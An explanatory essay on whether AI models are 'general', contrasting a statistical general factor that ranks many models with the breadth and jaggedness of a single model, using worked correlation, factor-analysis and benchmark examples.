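# General ability across many AI models and breadth within a single model

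## What it means to call AI models general

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to what a user types. People call these systems general, or general-purpose, because one model can draft a contract, write software, work through a mathematics problem and summarise a medical paper. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Morris, Altman and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026) that this term assumes an advanced system will be highly capable across a broad set of tasks, much as people are.

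Most evidence about the generality of AI models comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score matrix is a table of results from many benchmarks, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) builds one from 39 models and 14 benchmarks. More than half of its cells are empty, partly because the newer benchmarks did not exist when the older models came out.

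A very small score matrix, with figures that Morris and colleagues collected for two Google models, is enough to show how one reads such a table:

| Model | AIME 2025 (problems solved, out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 (per cent solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Reading down a column shows which model is better at that task, while a row shows what a single model is good at. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks here.

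Scores are harder to compare along a row than down a column. Two models tested under the same conditions on the same test are easy to compare, but 13.20 problems and 41 per cent have no common unit, and even with a common unit, one test might be easier than the other. Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro better at mathematics than at visual puzzles therefore requires a standard from outside the table. Comparisons down a column are between-model comparisons. The scores along a row form one model's profile, and questions about how that model's skills relate to each other are within-model questions.

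### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation measures how closely models' scores on two tests go together. It compares how far each model is above or below the average of all the models on one test with how far it is above or below the average on the other. The correlation is positive, up to +1, if high scores on one test go with high scores on the other. It is near 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated, and negative, down to −1, if high scores on one go with low scores on the other.

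The calculation needs a set of models. A single model has only one score in mathematics and one in coding, so there is no variation from which to compute a correlation. Two models are hardly better. The correlation in the table above is +1, but this is uninformative because any two points lie on a straight line.

A set of tests forms a positive manifold if every pair of tests is positively correlated, however weakly. In one of Krakauer's comparisons, which covers six benchmarks, a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge correlate at only 0.04, and the pair still counts as positive.

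The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in people in 1904. One group of his subjects consisted of thirty-three boys at an English preparatory school. He took their standing in four school subjects from examination results, adjusted for age, and tested how finely each boy could tell which of two tones was higher. For the twenty-two boys who took music lessons he also had a ranking of musical ability, and he based the pitch and music figures on those boys. Before any correction for errors of measurement, the correlations looked like this:

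| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Boys who did well in Latin and Greek tended to do well in mathematics, and even to be better at distinguishing musical pitches.

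Spearman proposed that one common element, which he called general intelligence, ran through all six measures, strongly in some and weakly in others. The statistical part of this idea is now called the general factor, the single variable that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores across a population. In practice, each boy (or each model) gets one number, a weighted sum of his standings on all the tests, with weights chosen so that the number follows the shared variation as closely as possible. A test's loading is how strongly its scores follow the factor. Spearman put the loading at 0.99 for classics and 0.70 for music. Squaring one of these loadings gives the share of the variation on that test associated with the factor, which for music is 0.49, or about half.

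Those exact values deserve some caution, because he made large corrections for measurement error and had to guess the size of some of the errors. The pattern itself is much better supported. Krakauer cites replications across many test batteries and populations, in which the leading component, which is closely related to the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

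Spearman also noted that the best musician at the same school was far from the top intellectually. He saw no contradiction, because a correlation describes a tendency across a group, and any one boy can depart from it.

Researchers have since put models in the place of the boys, and the pattern is, if anything, stronger: Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found every pair of tests positively correlated across 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, with 79.4 per cent of the variation on one component. (A configuration is one model at one setting of how much effort it spends.)

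### Three claims behind one word

Calling AI models general can mean at least three different things, and there can be excellent evidence for one of them and none for the others.

The ranking claim is that models that do better on one test tend to do better on the rest, so one factor orders the models and a single number per model captures most of the differences among them. To check this, a researcher needs to give many models the same set of tests. The result describes that population of models. Psychologists have had this sense of "general" in mind, and Krakauer opens with a reminder that "general intelligence" in their literature describes correlations between abilities, however many abilities there are.

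The breadth claim is that a single model is competent over a wide range of tasks. In principle, one row of the score matrix is enough to examine it. But the row has to include many tasks, and evaluators have to specify the range those tasks represent. They also need some measure of difficulty, because "competent" has no meaning without one. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is stricter and reserves "generality" for the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the range of human experience, so the tests must be new to both the system and its developers. A long list of familiar tasks would not be enough, because developers can prepare a system for each of them.

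A general factor can rank people on a set of tests without showing how wide a range of tasks any one of them can do. Chollet uses physical fitness as an example. He expects that if a group of people took athletic tests such as a sprint, a marathon, a swim and some basketball throws, their results would correlate and a factor of physical fitness would emerge. That factor would be useful, but it would not imply that a very fit person can handle any physical task. Human bodies cannot cope with the deep ocean or the surface of Venus, and the factor would not reflect this limit because sensible fitness tests include only tasks that people can do.

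The transfer claim holds that improving one skill in a model improves its other skills too. Even a complete score matrix of finished models cannot test this. A researcher has to train one model further on one task and measure its performance on the other tasks before and after, preferably alongside a copy that went through the same procedure without the training on that task. Comparing last year's model with this year's is not enough, because the developer may have worked on mathematics, coding and law separately in the meantime. All three scores would then rise together even if none of the work on one had helped the others.

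A skill can improve without others improving, and Chollet gives a simple case. His hypothetical program stores every situation it has met in a video game together with the right move, and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. More data would make it better at that game but at nothing else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. The example is from 2019, and a system built for one game is a poor guide to how today's language models respond to training. But it does show that a high and rising score is not by itself evidence of transfer.

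From here on, "transfer" means the effect that improving a model on one task has on its performance on another. Zhu uses the word differently. Zhu predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven, and describes success as requiring transfer across benchmarks. This involves no training. It tests whether, across models, scores on some benchmarks help predict scores on others, which is relevant to the ranking claim.

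### How the claims run together

People have long treated claims about how individuals differ as claims about what one individual can do. Spearman derived his factor from the scores of many people, but according to Science News' *Essence of g*, he took it for a marker of "a person's facility for reasoning about any and all mental tasks".

Writing about AI also tends to confuse general ability across many models with breadth within a single model. Krakauer is careful with the psychological definition, but proposes that whether a model is approaching AGI should be a claim about "the time-dependent structure of its benchmark correlation matrix", which only a set of models can have. Chollet separates skill from generality more sharply than most, yet writes that his "extreme generalization", an ability of one system, corresponds to the general factor in psychology. Names can create the same confusion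 without any argument. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that labelled the factor it had found across models "Artificial General Ability", and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across 156 models as strong evidence for a "general capability" factor. Both labels are defensible as names for scores that rank models, but a reader who sees them in a headline will probably take them to mean that the models can do most things.

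Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, trace the habit to what they call the standard analysis of intelligence, which they say psychology and AI research share. It treats intelligence as a capacity that an individual has, that covers tasks in any context, and that can be measured in everybody on one scale. The standard analysis therefore assumes both the ranking claim (a single scale) and the breadth claim (wide coverage). Barack and Jaegle reject the whole analysis, arguing that performance depends on an agent's surroundings as well as on the agent. The two claims need separate evidence even if one does not reject the whole analysis. Psychologists use the term ergodicity for the condition under which the structure of differences between individuals would also hold within each individual over time.

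### Jagged profiles

The distinction is pressing for AI because a single model's performance can be so uneven across tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked about a quarter faster, with better results. On another task, chosen because the model handled it badly, 84 per cent of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, against 60 to 71 per cent of those with it. The model could do well on one task and badly on another that seemed about equally hard to the consultants. The experiment measured people working with a model that is now long out of date, so it provides little evidence about present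 systems.

Here, a jagged profile is one with large gaps in performance between tasks that are similar by a stated measure, usually difficulty for humans. Morris and colleagues make this measure explicit by expressing each score as its distance from the human average in human standard deviations (the typical spread of people's scores). On AIME, the human average is 6.24 problems and the standard deviation is 3.5, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 13.20 is 1.99 standard deviations above average. On ARC-AGI-1, the human average is 64.2 per cent and the standard deviation is 22.8, so the same model's score of 41 per cent is 1.02 standard deviations below average. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model is in roughly the top 3 per cent for mathematics and the bottom 16 per cent for visual reasoning.

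However, the mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline from a more ordinary sample. The mathematics score would look even higher against ordinary adults, so a common baseline would presumably widen the gap. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as a worked example of the method, and two tests are far too few to describe a model.

Under this definition, a model whose strong and weak tasks matched the typical human pattern would count as smooth, because people are uneven too. Particular gaps can also close. On the same measure, Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on both tests, at 2.29 and 0.47. But newer systems are still jagged in general. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for that report, lists gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions among the achievements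 of leading systems, but also calls their performance "jagged", with failures at some seemingly simple tasks.

These two bodies of evidence are hard to reconcile. Models rank in much the same order from test to test, and one number per model captures most of that order. Yet the same model can do better than nearly all human experts at one task and worse than most people at another that people do not find especially hard. If a single factor accounts for most of the variation in scores, one would expect a model with a high value on that factor to be good at nearly everything, but the top-ranked models often are not.

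## How a general factor is found across many models

Computing a general factor turns a matrix of test scores into a loading for each test and a score on the factor for each model. Ilić applied this computation to AI early on, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), and redid the study with the psychologist Gilles Gignac in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024). Three of the twelve tests in the later study are enough to show every step. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems. The third test is a set of high-school questions on European history.

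### From scores to a component

Scores on different tests have different averages and spreads, so the first step is to standardise each column. For each score x, one subtracts the column's average m and divides by its standard deviation s:

z = (x − m) / s

The 591 models in the study averaged 18.09 per cent on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 21.41, and 60.70 per cent on European history, with a standard deviation of 29.11. A score of 40 per cent therefore becomes +1.02 on GSM8K and −0.71 on history. Every column now has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the table no longer shows which tests were hard for the models as a group.

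The next step is to correlate every pair of columns. For two tests, one multiplies each model's two z-scores together, adds up the products over all N models and divides by N − 1. The three tests give:

| | GSM8K | European history |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | | 0.68 |

The third step is to combine the tests into one weighted sum per model:

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃

The aim is to choose the weights so that c varies as much as possible from model to model. Larger weights would always produce more variation, so the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. The resulting c is the first principal component. If R is the full correlation matrix, with 1s on its diagonal, the best weights w satisfy

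R w = λ w

Multiplying R by w only rescales w, by a factor of λ. λ is the largest number for which this is possible, and it equals the variance of c. In the example, λ is 2.37, and the weights are 0.58 for HellaSwag, 0.55 for GSM8K and 0.61 for history.

Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so three columns have a total variance of 3, and the component's share of variance is 2.37 / 3, or 79 per cent. With p tests and a component variance of λ, the share is λ / p. The share can never be zero, and even three unrelated tests would give 33 per cent. If all the correlations are roughly equal to r, the share is about (1 + (p − 1)r) / p, which is close to r for a long list of tests. A claim that one component explains 75 per cent of the variance is therefore mostly a claim about the average correlation.

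A test's loading is its weight multiplied by the square root of λ, and it equals the correlation between the test and the component. The loadings here are 0.89, 0.84 and 0.93. A model's score is the weighted sum of its z-scores. A model one standard deviation above average on HellaSwag, average on GSM8K and two standard deviations above average on history would score 0.58 + 0 + 1.22, or 1.8, which is about 1.2 standard deviations above the average model.

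### Factor models

A principal component is just a summary of the scores. A factor model (a statistical model, not an AI one) is a hypothesis about how the scores arise. Under this hypothesis, each standardised score is the test's loading ℓ times the AI model's value g on a factor that nobody observes directly, plus a remainder e that is particular to the test:

z = ℓg + e

Psychologists call this kind of factor model reflective, because the scores are supposed to reflect the factor. If the remainders on different tests are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests must equal the product of their loadings. In the example, the loadings that satisfy this are 0.82 for HellaSwag, 0.71 for GSM8K and 0.96 for history (0.82 × 0.71 is 0.58, the correlation between HellaSwag and GSM8K). The average of the squared loadings is 0.70, so the factor accounts for 70 per cent of the variance.

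This is lower than the component's 79 per cent, though the data are the same. A component includes some of the variation specific to a single test, while a factor model assigns that variation to the remainder. According to *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), factor analysis was originally designed to separate shared variation from test-specific variation. Ilić (2023) preferred factor analysis because components can inflate the share of variance, but found that the models' scores from the two methods correlated at 0.99. The choice of method therefore hardly affects how models are ranked, but it does matter when comparing shares of variance between studies.

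A factor model can also fail to fit the data, whereas a principal component exists for any score matrix. With three tests, a single factor has as many loadings as there are correlations, so the perfect fit above is uninformative. With twelve tests, it has only twelve loadings to reproduce 66 correlations, and it may well fail. Even a good fit would not show what inside the AI models, if anything, corresponds to g.

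Researchers must also decide how many components or factors to keep. One method is parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same shape as the real one, extract components from them, and keep only the real components that are larger than the random ones.

One more statistic, omega hierarchical, measures how well a plain total of all the test scores reflects the general factor. It is the share of the variance in that total which comes from the general factor:

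ωₕ = (sum of the general-factor loadings)² / (variance of the total)

In the example, the loadings add up to 2.49, and the square of that sum is 6.20. The variance of the total is the sum of all the entries in R, which is 7.10, so omega hierarchical is 0.87. It is higher than the 70 per cent because the remainders on different tests partly cancel out when one adds the scores. Some test batteries also have smaller factors that only a group of related tests share. Those factors increase the variance of the total without adding to the numerator, so they lower omega hierarchical.

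### The early studies

In a 2023 preprint, Ilić analysed all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available language models, and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in their scores. Most of the tests covered individual school and professional subjects from a single multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, so high correlations between them are not very surprising.

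The 2024 study was more careful. The leaderboard had grown to 3,862 models, many of them arguably too similar to count as separate cases, so Ilić and Gignac dropped 85 per cent, leaving the 591. They also grouped questions into twelve tests meant to represent four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematics, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing.

All 66 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical human samples. But the planned factor model, with a general factor above the four abilities, produced negative variances, which are impossible. Neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model fitted well. The model that fitted acceptably had a general factor on all twelve tests, a weaker second factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra links between tests that were especially similar. Ilić and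 Gignac arrived at this model after seeing the data, and one of their four measures of fit still missed its usual cut-off.

In that version, the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, more than is usual in people. A mathematics test covering algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading, at 0.96. The reported omega hierarchical was 0.94, above the mid to high 0.80s usual for human test batteries. However, putting the paper's own average loading (0.81) and average correlation (0.73) into the formula gives only about 0.87. Both values indicate a strong factor, but the lower one would be in the human range, which makes the comparison with people less certain.

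Part of the general factor's strength probably comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, far more than a person could answer without getting tired, and longer tests contain less random error. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, and they accept that this may have inflated the factor.

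Ilić and Gignac named the factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, because they would expect evidence of the latter to include performance on spatial as well as verbal tests. They also considered whether the factor measures achievement rather than intelligence. Like Chollet, they associate intelligence with solving new problems, and a language model may have met similar problems in its training text. They compare language models with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson was built for that quiz and would probably have done badly at reasoning tasks. Language models also often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open, but the argument for achievement seems stronger, because their twelve tests don't distinguish solving a new problem from having learned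 the answer to a similar one.

Other early work found more than one dimension. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, according to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used components for forecasting in their work on "observational scaling laws". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that a handful of components captured much of the variation in scores and rose predictably with training compute within some families of models. Researchers could therefore study trends using existing models, without training a new series.

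### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both approaches need a reasonably full table. Tables for frontier models are seldom full, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once every new model gets nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues built a method for tables with many missing scores. Their data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four cells in five were empty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the method for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

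Their method skips the correlation matrix. It gives every AI model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts each score as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50 per cent. Its score levels off near 100 per cent if its capability is far above the difficulty, and near zero if it is far below. The slope controls how quickly scores rise in between. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predictions as close as possible to the known scores.

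Two models can be placed on the same scale without sharing a benchmark. If one was tested only on old, easy benchmarks and the other only on new, hard ones, the results of models tested on some of each link the two. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 had a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83 per cent for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. The published index uses a different scale, and by mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

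This is essentially a factor model with one factor and curved relationships. Ho and colleagues chose a single capability number for simplicity and say that it is not literally true, so the index's existence is not evidence that one dimension is enough. The errors in its predictions are better evidence on that question. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted on average for 81 per cent of the variation in actual scores. The errors also had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

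The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Even so, correlations across subjects are high. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between models' rankings on benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

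### What remains after the first component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is a principal component analysis of almost the same data, limited to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component had positive weights on all its listed benchmarks and captured about half the variance. The second component was borderline significant in parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

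The second component has high positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on understanding video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The method makes a model's position on this component uncorrelated with its overall rank. Most of the benchmarks had missing scores, and Epoch AI filled each gap from the five most similar models before running the analysis, which could make the data look more regular than they are.

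The second component does seem to be more than an accident of that procedure, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar one by another route. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, filling 23.3 per cent of the table. To decide how many factors to use, they hid some of the known scores, predicted them with different numbers of factors, and found the smallest error with two. (They attribute Ilić's 85 per cent to the study of 591 models, but it comes from the earlier preprint.)

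In their analysis, all 133 benchmarks loaded on the first factor with the same sign. This result is less impressive because they had first used the two-factor method to fill in more than three-quarters of the table. When they checked the published scores alone, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the models' values on the factor. The second factor had coding and long documents at one end, and web search and competition mathematics at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were among the top five models on this factor, as they were in Epoch AI's analysis.

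Even the second factor can disappear with a smaller and fuller set of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor across ten widely reported benchmarks, and parallel analysis did not support a second. The factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

These shares, from about half to 85 per cent, come from different tests, methods and sets of models, so they are not competing estimates of the same quantity. The set of models matters because the first component's share changes over time, as Krakauer found.

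### Ranking models and filling in missing scores

The factor's most obvious use is ranking models that have taken different tests. Ho and colleagues checked their ranking against each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Estimated capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The time horizons came from software-related tasks, so this supports the ranking mainly for that kind of work. Small differences in the ranking mean little. The top ten models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 apart.

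The other use is to predict scores that nobody has measured. BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, adds the overall average, adjustments for how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is, and a correction from two factors. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. In a stricter test, they predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using only data that predated each model's release. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.83 points. The completed table also preserved 92.1 per cent of the rankings between pairs of models on the same benchmark, with a five-point margin allowed on the true scores.

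Zeng and Papailiopoulos show that a few scores for a new model can be used to predict its scores on benchmarks that already have scores from a number of other models. The median error is about five points, so half of the errors are larger than that, and a few are very large. The method uses a second factor and the known difficulty of each benchmark as well as the general factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not suggest that developers can stop testing, because running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails.

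Scores on an unfamiliar kind of test are harder to predict. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapted three tests from human neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks. But for one task, picture puzzles in which the model chooses the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern, the correlation was only 0.09, so a model's general rank in this group was almost no help in predicting its puzzle score. Ten models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely.

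## Why a strong factor is compatible with uneven models

The picture puzzles barely correlate with the general factor, so a model's rank predicts its puzzle score poorly. A model can be just as uneven on tests that correlate perfectly with the factor, because the factor comes from correlations between tests, which do not depend on how hard each test is.

### The parts of a score

Any score in a score matrix is the sum of five parts:

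score = m + a + t + p + e

Here m is the average of all the scores in the table. The model's level, a, is its average score minus m. The task's level, t, is the average score on that task minus m. Since t is the same for every model, the task levels together make up the shared profile. The fourth part, p, is how far a model scores above or below what its own level and the task's level would give. A model's values of p across all the tasks are its own profile. Finally, e is noise, which can make the same model score slightly differently on a second run.

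Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* has scores for three leading models of autumn 2026 on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

| | FrontierSWE v2 | AutomationBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 69.9 | 51.4 | 60.65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 61.2 | 53.9 | 57.55 |
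| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 65.5 | 41.4 | 53.45 |
| Average | 65.53 | 48.90 | 57.22 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 53.9 on AutomationBench is the sum of the table's average (57.2), Carbon's level (+0.3), AutomationBench's level (−8.3) and a remainder of +4.7. The remainder combines Carbon's own profile with noise, and the two can't be separated from a single run. On the same test, the remainder is −3.7 for GPT-6 Astra and −0.9 for Claude Fable 5.2.

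The example only shows how to do the sum, since percentages on different tests are not strictly comparable. Some of the figures come from Anthropic's own table, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so they are a developer's claims.

The same formula shows what happens when one compares two scores. For two models on one task, m and t are the same and cancel:

difference between two models = difference in a + difference in p + noise

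For one model on two tasks, m and a cancel instead:

difference between two tasks = difference in t + difference in p + noise

A model's overall level therefore has no effect on the gap between its own strong and weak tasks. A general factor essentially measures that level, so it can rank models very well and still contain no information about which tasks a given model is bad at.

### Why correlations leave out the shared profile

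The first step in calculating a factor is to subtract each column's average. Levels and own profiles average to zero down a column, so apart from noise the column's average is m + t. Subtracting it removes the shared profile before any correlations are calculated, leaving a + p + e.

In the three-test example from Ilić and Gignac's study, the models averaged 42.6 points lower on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, than on European history. The correlation between the two tests is 0.68, and that gap doesn't affect it. If every model had scored 10 points higher on GSM8K, the correlation would be the same.

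What does determine the correlation is how much the models' levels vary compared with everything else in their scores. Suppose that p and e vary by the same amount on every task, and that they are unrelated from one task to another and unrelated to the models' levels. The correlation between any two tasks is then

r = variance of a / (variance of a + variance of p + variance of e)

So a strong factor means that the models differ much more in level than in their own profiles. The task levels do not appear in the formula, so they can differ by any amount.

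### Uneven models with a perfect factor

An invented example shows that models can be very uneven even when the general factor is strong. The weakest model, A, scores 20, 60, 35 and 5 on four tasks. Models B, C and D score 10, 20 and 30 points more than A on every task.

| | Spreadsheets | Mathematics | Law | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Model B | 30 | 70 | 45 | 15 |
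| Model C | 40 | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Model D | 50 | 90 | 65 | 35 |

The column averages are 35, 75, 50 and 20. Subtracting them leaves −15, −5, +5 and +15 in every column. These columns are identical, so all six correlations are 1. The first component therefore has a variance of 4 out of a total of 4, which means one factor explains 100 per cent of the variance. Yet every model scores 55 points lower on clocks than on mathematics.

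Whether these profiles are jagged depends on how they compare with human scores, which the factor does not include. Suppose that ordinary people score 95 on clock reading and 50 on mathematics. Model D is then far better than people at mathematics and far worse at reading clocks, although it ranks first among the models on both.

A better model of the same kind would be just as uneven. If it scored 10 points above D on both mathematics and clocks, it would get 100 and 45, which is the same gap of 55. Further improvement would narrow the gap, but only because the mathematics score cannot exceed 100.

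The "100 per cent of the variance" explained by the single factor refers only to differences between the models. The factor explains 23 per cent of the variation in the sixteen scores themselves. The squared distances of these scores from the table's average of 45 add up to 8,600, and differences in level between the models account for 2,000 of this. The other 77 per cent comes from the profile that all the models share.

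### Even models with no factor

The reverse is also possible. Here are four more invented models, on three tasks:

| | Mathematics | Law | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Model F | 71 | 69 | 69 |
| Model G | 69 | 71 | 69 |
| Model H | 69 | 69 | 71 |

No model's best and worst scores differ by more than 2 points. Each column averages 70, and subtracting that average leaves entries of +1 or −1. The mathematics column becomes +1, +1, −1, −1, and the law column becomes +1, −1, +1, −1. Multiplying them model by model gives +1, −1, −1, +1, which adds up to zero. The products for the other two pairs of columns also add up to zero, so all the correlations are zero. The first component therefore explains a third of the variance, the minimum for three tests.

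These models are about as even as models can be, and they have no general factor. With real tests, differences of a point or two would probably be mostly noise, but that doesn't affect the argument, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the units.

The other two combinations are also possible. If every law score for models E to H were 40 points lower, the correlations would still be zero, but all four models would be very uneven. If models A to D had the same task level on every task, the correlations would still be 1, and all four models would be perfectly even. So the strength of the factor alone is not evidence of whether the models are even, nor is evenness evidence of a factor.

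Both tables are simpler than real data, where tests differ in how far they spread models out. The formula assumes that a better model gains the same number of points on every task. If four models score 20, 30, 40 and 50 on one test and 10, 30, 50 and 70 on another, the correlation is still 1, but the formula gives all four models own profiles. The weakest model is relatively better at the first test and the strongest at the second. A factor fully predicts these differences because they depend only on level. Own profiles in raw points can therefore look larger than they are, and standardising the columns first removes this effect.

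### What "90 per cent of the variance" leaves in points

Real factors explain less than 100 per cent, and the part that they leave out is larger than it sounds. Variance is in squared units. If models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points, their variance is 400. A factor that explains 90 per cent of it leaves 10 per cent, or 40, and the square root of 40 is about 6.3:

√0.1 × 20 ≈ 6.3 points

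Even a factor that explains 90 per cent of the variance leaves a typical miss of 6.3 points. If the misses follow a bell curve, about a third of scores are further than that from what the factor predicts, and one in twenty is more than 12 points away. With the same spread of scores, the typical miss would be about 9 points at 79.4 per cent, the share that Zhu found across twelve benchmarks, and 14 points at 50 per cent.

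Ilić and Gignac's figures give similar results. In the three-test example, GSM8K has a loading of 0.84 on the component and a standard deviation of 21.41, so predicting a model's score from the component leaves a typical error of about 12 points. That is large for a test where the average score was only 18. For European history, the typical error is about 11 points.

When one compares two models, both have a remainder, and the difference between two independent remainders of 6.3 points has a standard deviation of √2 × 6.3, or about 8.9 points. This makes it possible to work out how often the weaker model should win. The table below assumes bell-curve remainders that are unrelated from test to test, and a factor that explains 90 per cent of the variance on every test:

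| Stronger model's expected lead | Chance that the weaker model wins a given test | Chance that it wins at least one of twelve tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 37% | over 99% |
| 10 points | 13% | 82% |
| 20 points | 1.3% | 14% |

When one model leads another by 3 points on the general factor, the factor is not much better than a coin toss at predicting which will win a single test. Even a model with a 10-point lead will usually lose at least one test. Both can be true even when the factor is stronger than most that researchers have reported for AI models.

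### Top-ranked models that fail easy tasks

When a model ranks first but fails at something people find easy, as model D does with clocks, the most likely explanation is the shared profile. All the models are weak at that task, so the leader can be the best of them at it and still do it poorly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability C minus the benchmark's difficulty D. C corresponds roughly to the model's level, and the D values across benchmarks hold the profile that models share. The published ranking shows C but not D. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the method compares language models with each other, so D reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems on average. A benchmark that people find trivial can therefore have a very high D.

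Recent results on GDPx look like a shared weakness of this kind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as 206 tasks from eleven fields, such as law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, came first overall. One of the fields is alignment, which roughly means whether a model behaves as people would want it to. Claude Fable 5.2 had the previous best score in that field, 9.3 per cent, according to the benchmark's makers, whom thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra raised it to 37.6 per cent, largely through healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

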